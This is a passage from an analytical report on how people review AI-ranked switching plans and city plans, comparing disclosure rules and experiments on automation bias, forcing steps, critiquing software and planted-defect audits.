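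A February 2026 revision of the guidance introduced a "golden rule" that makes each party responsible for the accuracy of its AI-generated material. The version of 23 September 2026 changed what parties must disclose. Haycock explains that they must confirm that they used AI, describe what they used it for and how, and identify the paragraphs, sections or images concerned. They must also state what checks they made and accept responsibility for accuracy. If several experts contributed to a document, each one who used AI should make a separate declaration.

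Parties no longer have to name the tool. This makes the statement simpler, but an inspector who reads similar reports from different parties would find it harder to trace a shared bias to its source. Mike Kiely could spot one tool's bias towards refusal because he knew which reports it had written. Haycock also mentions no duty to disclose the weights behind a ranking or the plans that the software discarded.

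The guidance is not binding, but improper use of AI may count as unreasonable behaviour, for which a party may have to pay costs. In major infrastructure cases, the examiners can reject a submission that does not disclose where and how AI was used.

Planning and Environment Decisions Wales has published similar guidance, *How to use AI responsibly when preparing comments, evidence or submissions* (2026). Haycock notes its warning that people may have to explain their submissions at a hearing, including under cross-examination. Someone who had approved an AI draft without reading it would find that difficult. The Scottish Government has also published a policy for those who decide appeals, *Planning and Environmental Appeals*, which lets appeals staff choose whether to use AI, within approved uses.

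### Five requirements compared

The table compares these rules on what a reviewer needs to judge a plan and how others could tell that the reviewer had judged it.

| Rule | Competence | Information | Time | Power to reject | Proof that review took place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEQA | Not specified | Deciding body must consider the final report | No minimum for officials' reading | Yes | Agency certifies its own review; courts can examine the record |
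| NEPA, section 107 | Not specified | Agency supervises the sponsor's work | Maximum periods only | Implied by responsibility for the contents | Not specified |
| EU AI Act | Competence and training | System's limits and how to interpret its output | Not specified | Yes | Logs of the system, not of the reviewer's reasoning |
| GDPR | Expected by official guidelines | All relevant data, under the guidelines | Not specified | Expected by the guidelines | Courts can examine how strongly a decision depends on a score |
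| UK 2025 Act | Not specified | Extent of profiling | Not specified | Not specified, but hard to separate from "meaningful" | No set test |
| Planning Inspectorate guidance | Not specified | Disclosure of AI use; original documents behind summaries | Not specified | Examiners can reject undisclosed AI material in major cases | Parties state what they checked |

Time is the most neglected of the five. A trained planner with authority to reject any plan could satisfy most of these rules and still have only seconds to review each plan. The US federal deadlines could make this worse, because an agency that falls behind can save time by reading less.

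Certificates and declarations are weak proof of careful review, since a careless reviewer can sign them just as easily. California courts and courts applying the SCHUFA judgment consider more than the signature, but only after someone has sued, and they have to infer what the approver did from minutes, drafts or patterns of decisions. None of the six rules requires testing reviewers by having them judge plans without seeing the AI's ranking, or by planting defects for them to find.

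The evening choice of a switching plan may fall outside nearly all of these requirements. It needs no environmental report and involves no personal data, and the software may not count as high-risk. Separate EU rules on running the grid address competence by requiring control-room operators to be trained and certified. The grid company largely decides whether an operator has time to open the load tables, and whether anyone later checks that they did.

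## Which review procedures protect independent judgement?

A grid company or planning authority can try to protect its reviewers' independent judgement by withholding the AI's ranking until reviewers have formed a view, giving them software that criticises their own plans, redesigning the ranked list, or testing their work afterwards. Researchers have tried several of these procedures on other tasks, but none with reviewers of ranked grid or city plans.

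### Deciding before seeing the ranking

A cognitive forcing step makes people think about a case before they can accept advice on it. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists serve a similar purpose. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested three such steps in *To Trust or to Think*. The 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified an ingredient and ranked four substitutes for it. In a quarter of the cases, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates, so all four substitutes were for the wrong ingredient.

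Some participants saw the advice immediately, with an explanation. Others had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first and then decide whether to change it.

| | No AI | Advice shown immediately | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases: chose the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong: chose the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: followed the AI | n/a | 64% | 48% |
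| How complex the system seemed (1 to 5) | 3.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

The forcing steps recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to wrong advice. Choosing first worked no better than waiting or clicking, so the benefit may come from any pause in which people look at the case themselves.

Overall accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the steps also led people to reject some good advice. The averages imply that when the AI was right, participants were right about 67 per cent of the time with a forcing step and 72 per cent without one. That difference is within the margin of error, but if it is real it matters for plan review, where flawed recommendations should be much rarer than one in four. For every 100 plans, two of them flawed, a forcing step would prevent about 0.4 mistakes and cause about five. It would then be worth having only if approving a flawed plan did at least 13 times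 as much harm as passing over a good one, as it easily would if the flawed plan could cause a blackout.

Later tests have had mixed results. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment with 373 people in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on psychiatric judgements about the risk of violence. The steps were least effective for people who do not enjoy thinking hard, and Buçinca and colleagues also found that the benefit depended on this trait.

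Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing plan review with planted defects in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They gave 214 people an AI's step-by-step plans for writing tasks, such as summarising a news article, and the drafts based on those plans. Three of the five plans had a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant steps. After a first rating, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another had to pick the most critical step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth only clicked to continue.

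People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest defects, and those who considered a failed step missed the most. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group with no prompt. Participants still found the question about a failed step more helpful, so reviewers' preferences may be a poor guide for organisations choosing a prompt.

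A second analysis in the same paper may have been coded backwards. It appears to show that prompting people to look for assumptions made them less accurate than giving them no prompt. But it also reverses the order of all four groups in the raw figures, and it shows people doing better on flawed plans than on sound ones, when the raw figures show the opposite. If the coding was backwards, the analysis would be evidence in favour of the assumptions prompt.

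Reviewers who decide first may become attached to their own answer and disregard good advice, but the evidence suggests that this is not inevitable. The pathologists described earlier recorded their own estimates first, and the AI still influenced their final answers. In the writing experiment, people who looked for assumptions changed their first rating more often than people with no prompt, although the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for individual traits.

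Reviewers could also commit to requirements, rather than to a plan, before they see the ranking. A grid operator could note the hours and lines at risk and any substation where a crew is working. A planning officer could list what the site must keep. Reviewers would then have a standard for judging the top-ranked plan without having a favourite of their own to defend. This suggestion rests on reasoning, and nobody has tested it on plans.

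### Software that criticises the reviewer's plan

A critiquing system comments on a solution the person has already proposed. *Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006) describes how ONCOCIN, a program that suggested treatments to doctors, became one. Doctors complained most often about having to keep overriding its suggestions, so its designers changed it to let the doctor propose a treatment first. The program then commented only if its own plan differed enough to matter.

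ONCOCIN compared the doctor's plan with its own. Other critiquing programs only check the person's work for known problems, without computing a solution. Such a program would suit grid review, because a load-flow simulator can test a switching plan regardless of who drew it up. It might warn the operator that a plan overloads a line at eight in the morning without recommending another plan.

The best-known experiment took place in blood banks, where technologists identify antibodies in a patient's blood that could react with a transfusion. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)*, Guerlain, Smith and colleagues (1995) compared technologists who used a critiquing system with others who had no computer support. Across four cases, those with the system misdiagnosed significantly less often, and a difference that large would arise by chance fewer than five times in a million. This is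 strong evidence that criticism helps professionals, but it doesn't show that criticism works better than a recommendation, because nobody in the comparison group received one.

This approach requires reviewers to produce a plan before the software can criticise it. A grid operator can do that for a few substations, but a planning officer cannot do it for a whole district. The criticism is also difficult to time. Irandoust reports that designers who had to ask for criticism did so only when repairs had become too expensive, while automatic criticism could break their concentration.

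A critic that raises no objection can also mislead the operator. If the software has no data on the crew at a substation, it will not flag switching there, and the operator may take the lack of criticism as a sign that the plan is sound. A critic should therefore list what it has checked, even when it finds nothing wrong.

### Support throughout the decision

Software can help people understand a situation as it develops, instead of presenting a finished answer. Zhang, Feger and colleagues tested this in *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. In each of three emergencies, the pilot had to choose another airport using one of four versions of a tablet program.

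Every version listed the surrounding airports in a table with their runways, weather, and the flight time and fuel needed to reach them. The basic version did only this. The recommendation version also sorted the airports by total score and recommended up to three. The continuous support version made no recommendations, but it was available before anything went wrong and marked possible problems in yellow and red. The last version gave continuous support during normal flight and recommendations in an emergency.

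The scores were weighted sums, as in many planning tools, so this is the closest recent experiment to the review of ranked plans. The third emergency also worked like a planted-defect test. A power cut had closed Hamburg's airport, and the software recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. It did not account for traffic, although other flights to Hamburg would also be diverted to Hanover. The researchers had told the pilots that the software used only the information shown in the table.

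| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Basic table | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Continuous support, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

The recommendations clearly made matters worse, since a rise from one to six would happen by chance only about 2 per cent of the time. There is much less evidence that continuous support solves the problem. If it were no better than recommendations, a gap at least as wide as four against six would still arise about six times in ten. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025), a follow-up, reports that continuous support led to less overreliance, which is a stronger claim than these numbers justify.

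The pilots' reasoning also gives the idea some support. Three of the eight pilots who received recommendations set them aside and worked out their own options. Two of the eight thought of the traffic, and both were among those three. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), an experiment on medical emergencies, participants similarly used a running summary of the patient's condition to form early decisions and check their own logic.

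After an engine failure, pilots with continuous support decided 99 seconds sooner on average than those with the basic table, and pilots with recommendations decided 85 seconds sooner. Continuous support helped most when the pilots had prepared for the emergency that occurred. In the Hamburg case, most had been preparing for an urgent landing, so their plans helped little.

The coloured marks also biased the pilots. The program marked Berlin's slightly wet runway in red, and many pilots who saw the mark found it hard to ignore, although pilots considered the runway safe. Seven of the eight pilots with the basic table chose Berlin, compared with four of those with continuous support and none of those with recommendations alone. The Dutch grid tool also uses yellow and red, so its warning thresholds could steer operators even without a ranking.

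For the grid, continuous support could mean showing operators during the day which lines are forecast to come close to their limits the next day. When the list of plans appeared in the evening, operators would already know the problem the plans had to solve.

### Changing the list

Putting plans in random order removes the advantage of being first, as the hotel searches on Expedia showed. It also removes the help that a good ranking gives to a reviewer who cannot read every plan. A reviewer who opens five of 25 plans in random order has a one in five chance of seeing the best one. Shuffling therefore suits a short list, or one where similar plans are grouped and the order is random within each group.

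Hiding the total score while showing the score on each objective would encourage reviewers to compare plans objective by objective, but it would make a long list harder to narrow down. An organisation could reveal the totals after reviewers have made a provisional choice, which would require them to judge the plans for themselves first.

Letting reviewers change the weights gives them more control, but they may use it to justify a choice they have already made. Some pilots in the diversion experiment could edit the criteria behind the recommendations. When the software did not recommend the airport they favoured, several of them relaxed criteria they considered unimportant until it did, then took the result as confirmation. One pilot could not get the software to recommend the favoured airport and reconsidered the choice. Zhang and colleagues call this negotiation.

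A small change in the weights can put a different plan first, so reviewers can easily adjust them to favour the plan they already prefer. Reviewers could set their weights before they see any plans, as some pilots suggested for their own criteria, and the software could record later changes. It could also show how often each plan ranks first across all possible weights, so reviewers can see when the top place depends heavily on the weights chosen.

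Some good compromises never rank first under any choice of weights, so reviewers also need to be able to add or edit plans. The pilots similarly wanted to search for airports missing from the table, pin some to the top, hide others, and fill in a column for considerations the software did not cover. *AI Watchdog* cites a study suggesting that editable steps help. People found it easier to check and steer an AI's data analysis when it was divided into smaller goals and assumptions that they could edit.

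### Explanations that make checking easier

*A Beautiful Mind* (2025) describes the usual design as "recommend and defend", where the AI gives its answer and then argues for it. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, the maze study mentioned earlier, treats engaging with such an argument as a strategic choice that people make when it seems worth the effort.

A simple model makes the idea more precise. A reviewer who weighs costs and benefits will check a plan if

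> *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the plan is flawed, *d* is the chance that a check would reveal the flaw, *L* is the loss the reviewer would avoid by finding it, and *c* is the effort of checking. If two plans in 100 are flawed and a check finds half of the flaws, checking is worthwhile only when the loss is more than 100 times the effort. An explanation that halves the effort lowers that figure to 50. One that merely makes the plan sound sensible lowers the reviewer's estimate of *p* and so discourages checking.

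Showing reviewers the AI's complete working may help more than showing them part of it. In a study cited by *AI Watchdog*, people relied less on wrong answers when the AI showed part of its solution than when it gave no explanation, and least when it showed the whole solution. For a switching plan, the equivalent of the whole solution is the full load table, opened at the worst hour, because the operator can check it against the grid company's own simulator.

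The diversion experiment suggests that professionals also want to know what the software's figures include. Seventeen of the 32 pilots asked about this, for example whether the fuel remaining at an airport included the final reserve. Only three wondered why the software had recommended a particular airport, and four asked how it weighted the criteria. A grid operator might similarly ask whether a loading figure allows for a line out for maintenance. A list of definitions would answer such questions better than a paragraph arguing for the plan.

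Explanations might also warn reviewers about unfairness in a tool. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 lay people to make parole decisions unaided, with an AI recommendation, and with a recommendation plus a chart of the AI's possible ethnic bias. Average accuracy stayed close to 60 per cent. The average gap in accuracy between white and African-American candidates was 27 percentage points when participants decided unaided, 17 with the recommendation, and 11 with the chart added.

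That fall is probably an artefact of the unequal numbers of cases. Participants decided eight cases alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart, and small samples produce larger gaps by chance. An unbiased person with 60 per cent accuracy would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points respectively. The researchers ran a simulation and concluded that the unequal numbers did not matter, but this calculation suggests that they could account for nearly all of the fall. The experiment is therefore not good evidence that a warning about bias helps, though one may still be useful to planning officers.

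### Time, second reviewers and written reasons

Organisations can also change the conditions of review, though the case for doing so rests mainly on reasoning. Protected time is the most basic measure. If a planner has 30 minutes and each plan takes three minutes to check, the list should have no more than ten plans, however many the software finds. But time alone may not be enough. In the Hamburg case, the pilots had no time pressure, and six of the eight who received recommendations still overlooked the traffic.

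A second reviewer adds most when they see neither the ranking nor the first reviewer's choice. One pilot in the diversion experiment explained from experience that when a captain names an airport first, the first officer tends to agree, and the crew loses its second opinion.

Even a blind second reviewer will miss some of the same flaws. Suppose each reviewer misses 20 per cent of flaws. If their misses were unrelated, the pair would miss only 4 per cent. But if half of each reviewer's misses were flaws that nobody could detect from the data provided, such as a power plant's false declaration of its output, the pair would miss about 11 per cent. Giving the second reviewer a different source of data might therefore help more than adding a third reviewer. A second review doubles the staff time, so an organisation might reserve it for high-risk plans and a random sample of the rest.

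Many organisations ask reviewers for reasons only when they depart from the recommendation. This makes agreeing easier than disagreeing, much as accepting a figure was the easier choice in the greenhouse gas experiment. Requiring written reasons for approvals too would remove that difference. A useful form would ask for the chosen plan's main weakness and the best alternative, because a reviewer can copy a generic reason such as "meets all requirements" from one case to the next. Reviewers could still have an AI write the reasons, so someone needs to question them in person about a few of their decisions.

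Leyli-abadi and colleagues propose "mirroring", in which software shows people patterns in their own behaviour so that they can notice their biases. For instance, an operator might learn that they had opened only the top-ranked plan on 28 of the last 30 evenings. Such feedback is easy to provide, but making it a performance target would encourage operators to open plans without reading them.

### Planted-defect audits

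An organisation can plant defects in its own plans to measure how many its reviewers catch, and doing so may also lead them to check more carefully. In the simple model above, reviewers have little reason to check when only 2 per cent of plans are flawed. If three plans in every 100 contain a planted defect, the share of flawed plans rises to about 5 per cent, and the loss from a missed flaw needed to make checking worthwhile falls by more than half. Reviewers have this added reason to check only if they know that audits take place but not when.

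The defects should include considerations that the software leaves out as well as errors in its figures. The Hanover recommendation is a good model for the first kind because everything in the table was correct. Auditors should first try each defect on a group that cannot see the ranking, and keep only those that most of the group recognises. In the second emergency of the diversion experiment, a passenger had a heart attack and the software recommended Casablanca. Four pilots consulted beforehand had said they would fly to Faro or return to Tenerife, yet 31 of 32 participants chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who had only the basic table. An auditor who had counted Casablanca as a mistake would have failed nearly everyone for a defensible decision.

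Audits take up reviewers' time and can damage their trust in the organisation, particularly if managers use the results to punish individuals. A planted plan must also never reach the grid. The safest way to prevent this is to hold every approved plan until a final automatic check has screened out the planted ones.

### A specification for a meaningful review role

The table lists what a reviewer of a ranked grid or city plan should be able to do. "Experiment" means researchers have tested something similar on another task.

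| | The reviewer should be able to | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| See | The problem before any plans: forecast overloads, or the site and its constraints | Experiment with pilots, inconclusive |
| See | The ranking only after recording requirements or a provisional choice | Experiments on forcing steps, mixed results |
| See | Scores on each objective, with definitions, weights and known omissions | Reasoning, supported by pilots' questions |
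| See | How many plans the software discarded, and why | Reasoning |
| Ask for | A check of any plan, including the reviewer's own | Experiment by Guerlain and colleagues |
| Ask for | The full workings behind a score | Experiments on explanations |
| Ask for | A clearly different plan, or the same plan under another forecast | Reasoning |
| Ask for | More time or a blind second review | Reasoning |
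| Change | The weights, with a record of each change | Reasoning; pilots' behaviour shows the risk |
| Change | Any plan on the list, or add a new one | Reasoning |
| Refuse | Every plan, with no more paperwork than an approval requires | Experiment on correcting errors; otherwise reasoning |

A Dutch grid operator could begin a half-hour evening review by spending five minutes on the forecast loads, noting the hours and lines at risk. The software would then show ten plans grouped by substation, without total scores. The operator would spend two minutes on each, then use the last five minutes to test the chosen plan in the simulator and write down its main weakness. On days when the forecast shows no overload, the operator could skip the review.

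The reviewer of a city plan has weeks instead of minutes to assess it, but cannot redraw a district by hand. To change the plan, the reviewer would have to keep certain parts in place, such as a street or a school, and have the software plan the rest again. Because residents and developers may disagree about the weights used to rank plans, the authority should publish those weights with several contrasting layouts before the reviewer decides.

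The right to refuse also depends on having an alternative. An operator who rejects every switching plan in the evening still has a power line that will overload the next morning. Unless the company has kept another measure available, such as paying power stations to change their output, the operator will have to approve one of the plans.

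## Does independent review lead to better plans?

A reviewer who judges plans independently may still choose worse ones, as some pilots did when they drew routes that burned more fuel than the computer's. Researchers disagree about how often this happens. Some regard human approval as a real safeguard, and others find that overriding good software usually does harm. Ben Green, an expert on algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argues that people cannot do the job oversight rules give them. Nobody appears to have compared the results of grid or city plans with and without independent review, so most evidence comes from courts, child protection and laboratory tasks.

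### The case for human approval

Defenders of human approval argue that a person on the spot knows facts the software lacks, can weigh aims nobody gave it, and can answer for the decision. The strongest evidence for the first two claims comes from child protection.

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 4,681 cases in a US county where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly chosen families, the team could consult a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would later go into foster care. Children in those families had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the overall rate of investigation did not change.

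That result shows that the software helped the workers. To show that the workers also improved on the software, the study would have needed a third group in which the score alone decided, which was legally and practically impossible. Grimon and Mills instead estimated how well the score could have done by itself, and concluded that workers with the tool probably did better. The score used only past records, while the workers also knew what the caller had just reported. The workers also seem to have considered whether an investigation would help the child, not only how great the risk was. A grid operator who knows that a crew will be working at a substation has a similar advantage over software that lacks this information.

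In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) looked for the same advantage among college advisers at Georgia State University, where software flagged students at risk of failing. They tested whether the advisers' interventions were related to students' later results in ways the students' records could not explain. Five of 20 kinds of intervention passed, and the researchers estimate that about two in three interventions plausibly drew on information the algorithm did not have. Passing the test is necessary for expertise but does not prove it, and one or two kinds might have passed by chance.

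The idea that accountability improves decisions has less support. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied US bail judges who faced contested elections. Just before an election, these judges became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants, and shortly afterwards they returned to their usual practice. Misconduct by defendants awaiting trial hardly changed, so public scrutiny made the judges defer more but did not noticeably improve their decisions.

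### The case against overriding good software

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a plan reviewer does. In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), the same researchers repeated the analysis for generative AI. They had AI agents find the studies and extract the results, and checked small samples by hand.

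| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Results pooled | 370 | 1,955 |
| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 (171 results) |

The differences are in standard deviations, so −0.23 means that an average result for the combination would fall at about the 41st percentile of results for the better performer alone. In both analyses, AI helped people, but the stronger of the two, person or AI, did better on average alone than the combination did.

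The 2024 average combines two opposite results. When people did better than the AI, the two together did better than people alone, by 0.46. When the AI did better than people, the two together did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy, the AI with 73 per cent, and the two together with 69 per cent. The same study found that people identified birds with 81 per cent accuracy, the AI with 73 per cent, and the two together with 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when to trust the AI.

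Software can compare far more switching plans than a person can, so an operator who second-guesses its load calculations will probably make the result worse. But the experiments measured only the kinds of performance their designers chose. If an operator rejected a plan for a good reason that the scores didn't measure, such an analysis would count the decision as a loss.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) reached an even less favourable result when they studied officials' overrides in court. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* covers 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant. The judges overrode about 12 per cent of its recommendations to release and more than half of its recommendations to detain.

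Some judges are more lenient than the algorithm, so comparing raw misconduct rates would confuse leniency with skill. The researchers instead compared each judge's misconduct rate with the rate the algorithm would have had if it had released the same share of defendants. They could estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random.

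Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 per cent did no better than chance. On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. The remaining 10 per cent, about six judges, did better than the algorithm. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Both groups had similar years of experience, so an organisation might not find its best reviewers by seniority.

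*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in court, calls the evidence about the better judges suggestive, because the sample was small. It also cites a review of 22 observational studies, more than half of which had a serious risk of bias. Angelova and colleagues point out that their method works because bail judges have one narrow, measurable aim, and that it would be hard to apply where officials may lawfully pursue several. Officials who approve plans do pursue several aims, so the method would be hard to apply to plan review.

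The Irish architect and lecturer Garry Miley made a different case against human discretion in an essay for The Journal in November 2026. Irish councils adopt development plans in fairly general language and leave individual applications largely to planning officials. Miley argues that this works only if planners have near-perfect judgement, which few have, and that the resulting inconsistency has reduced public confidence in the system. In his view, AI could check applications against clear rules the same way every time, and people would decide what the rules could not cover.

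Miley gives no figures on how inconsistent Irish planners are. A council could measure this by giving the same applications to several officers who do not know each other's decisions. But consistency is only part of what people want from planning. The assessor Mike Kiely tested consistently looked for a reason to refuse every application.

### Green's argument and the replies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that the evidence shows people cannot perform the oversight these policies expect. He concludes that the policies therefore make faulty or controversial tools look legitimate without fixing them, give the public a false sense of security, and let agencies and suppliers escape responsibility by blaming the person who approved the decision.

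*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. If the same happened in plan review, reviewers would be less likely to amend flawed plans than sound ones.

However, reviewers can also shift blame to the software. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, compared bail cases in which judges received an algorithm's recommendation with cases in which they did not. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 per cent. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) explains that this happened even where the algorithm's predictions of risk had not changed. Albright argues that a mistake has less serious consequences for judges when they can say that the algorithm advised it. When an agency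 blames its reviewer for a bad plan, the reviewer may likewise blame the software.

Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight. Before adopting a tool, an agency would have to justify using an algorithm for that decision, considering how much discretion the decision needs and how far the algorithm can be trusted. If the agency planned to rely on human reviewers, it would need evidence that they could oversee the algorithm effectively. The public would then have to review and approve the agency's case through a democratic process.

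Most replies accept much of his diagnosis. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, agrees that overseers are unreliable and proposes designing their role around distrust, for instance by making them justify their decisions and decide collectively. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* criticises the EU AI Act's assumptions about human judgement but still considers oversight necessary. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) argues that better interfaces and better-designed jobs could improve poor oversight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the organisation priority over the interface, because a manager cannot meaningfully be responsible for a system that he or she does not understand and cannot change. This reasoning also applies to a reviewer who can choose only from the plans on the list.

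The child-protection trial is a better answer to Green than any of these proposals, because it suggests that people improved on an algorithm in real decisions. It also supports his alternative, since the agency tested the workers and the tool together instead of assuming that the workers would catch the tool's mistakes.

Approval in advance cannot deal with facts that arise later, so someone has to notice them on the day. For example, no public review of a grid tool would have revealed that one Dutch producer had declared zero output but was generating 70 megawatts.

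### Technical errors and value choices

A reviewer who rejects the top-ranked plan may be correcting a technical error or making a value choice. A technical error is a mistake by a standard that everyone involved accepts, such as a miscalculated load, a wrong forecast, or a plan that does worse than another on every agreed objective. A value choice is a decision about how much of one aim to give up for another.

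The comparison of bail judges at equal release rates suggests a way to distinguish different priorities from mistakes in plan review. Suppose one switching plan loads the busiest line to 90 per cent of its limit and requires three switching actions, while a second loads it to 95 per cent and requires one. An operator who prefers the second plan has given more weight to avoiding switching, and the scores don't show that this is wrong. If the operator picks a third plan, with 96 per cent loading and two switching actions, it is worse than the second on both objectives. Either the operator has made a mistake or the scores omit something the operator knows, and the company can ask the operator which it is.

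A single formula can contain both a technical assumption and a value choice. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) describes an AI assistant that helps people adjust such formulas, using school start times in San Francisco as an example. The model is designed to limit both transport costs and disruption. It approximates transport costs by the largest number of pupils who start at the same time, an assumption the school district could check against its bus bills.

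The model measures disruption as the average change in start time across ten schools. By that measure, moving five schools by 20 minutes is as disruptive as moving one school by 100 minutes, since both average ten minutes. Families at the one school might strongly disagree, and comparing bus costs can't resolve that disagreement. An engineer could choose the average because it is the usual measure, without realising that the choice is also a decision about fairness.

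### A crowded power line

Engineers in the British electricity market sometimes override a ranking, and analysts have estimated the cost. NESO, which runs Great Britain's electricity system, pays power stations and batteries to change their output so that supply matches demand. Its engineers normally take the cheapest action first. When they pass over a cheaper action for a more expensive one, NESO calls it a skip. Each skip overrides a ranking, although it is a ranking of single actions by price rather than of AI-generated plans.

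According to Dyke's *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*, the skip rate fell from 43 per cent in January 2025 to 32 per cent in December. LCP Delta's *Materiality of skip rates* (2025), a consultants' report for NESO, confirmed NESO's estimate that skips cost £26.56 million in the first nine months of that year. The estimate is probably too high, partly because the calculation assumes that engineers know in advance exactly how much power they will need.

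NESO's *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes*, which investigated the causes of skips, found that engineers' individual choices had only a weak effect. Contracts that hold some plants in reserve mattered more. When an engineer follows such a contract and leaves a reserved plant alone, the data still record a skip. The skip rate, like the agreement rate, is therefore poor evidence of how well people judge, and it supports the case for fewer overrides less than it seems to.

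The estimate also leaves out actions taken to relieve overloaded lines, where following the price order can itself be expensive. In an invented example, a battery behind a crowded line is due to discharge for one hour, which would push the line 100 megawatts over its limit. NESO can pay the battery's operator £3,000 to wait, or pay a wind farm £5,000 to reduce its output for that hour. The battery is cheaper, so NESO chooses it first, but an hour later the battery is still full and due to discharge again. If the line stays crowded for four hours, NESO pays £12,000, whereas turning down the wind farm once would have let the battery empty and cost £5,000.

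Kirk Wilson, Echbima and colleagues (2026), in *Dispatch Efficiency Beyond Energy*, estimate that this cycle cost an additional £58.2 million to £97.9 million in 2025. That is more than the estimated cost of skips, although the two figures cover different periods and actions.

Here others can check whether a reviewer's judgement is right. A load-flow calculation shows whether each option keeps the line within its limit, and simple addition shows which costs less over the four hours. An engineer who understands how batteries behave would be right to depart from the price order. Still, correcting the ranking once would be better than relying on every engineer to notice the problem on every shift. In mid-2026 NESO was considering a rule to turn down generators before batteries behind such lines. Reviewing the tool, as Green recommends, would then do more good than reviewing each decision.

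Even this rule depends partly on a policy judgement, because NESO also screened its options for their effect on carbon emissions. Ministers and regulators, rather than the engineer on duty, should decide how much extra cost is justified to avoid a tonne of carbon.

### St Stephen's Green

Miley's main example is the redevelopment of a shopping centre on St Stephen's Green, a park square in central Dublin. The city's development plan requires that "building heights respond to their surroundings". Miley suggests replacing this with a fixed limit, such as seven storeys, which software could check. An officer who miscounted and approved an eight-storey building would then have made a technical error, and the software would be more reliable than the officer.

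However, calculation alone cannot settle how many storeys a building should have. Suppose a planning tool ranks a seven-storey scheme above a five-storey one because it gives floor space twice the weight of sunlight in the park. One officer might reverse the order and another might restore it, without either having made a mistake. A study like the one on bail judges could not show which officer was right, because the two would have different aims.

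The value of independent judgement in such a case depends on who chose the weights. If Dublin's councillors adopted them after consulting the public, an officer who substitutes personal preferences makes the decision less democratic, and Miley's complaint about discretion is strong. If the weights are a supplier's defaults, an officer who follows the ranking lets a company decide how much sunlight the park should get. The officer would do better to ask the councillors to set the weights, even if the officer's own weights would have produced an attractive building. Green's demand for public approval before a tool is adopted is most persuasive here, because elected representatives are better placed to decide how much sunlight matters than whether a load calculation is accurate.

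Officers still have to judge some things that rules and weights do not settle. For example, the proposal for St Stephen's Green includes a striking new entrance that Miley says people on all sides agree is not quite right for the square. The council could hardly have written a rule against that entrance before seeing it, so someone had to judge it from the drawings.
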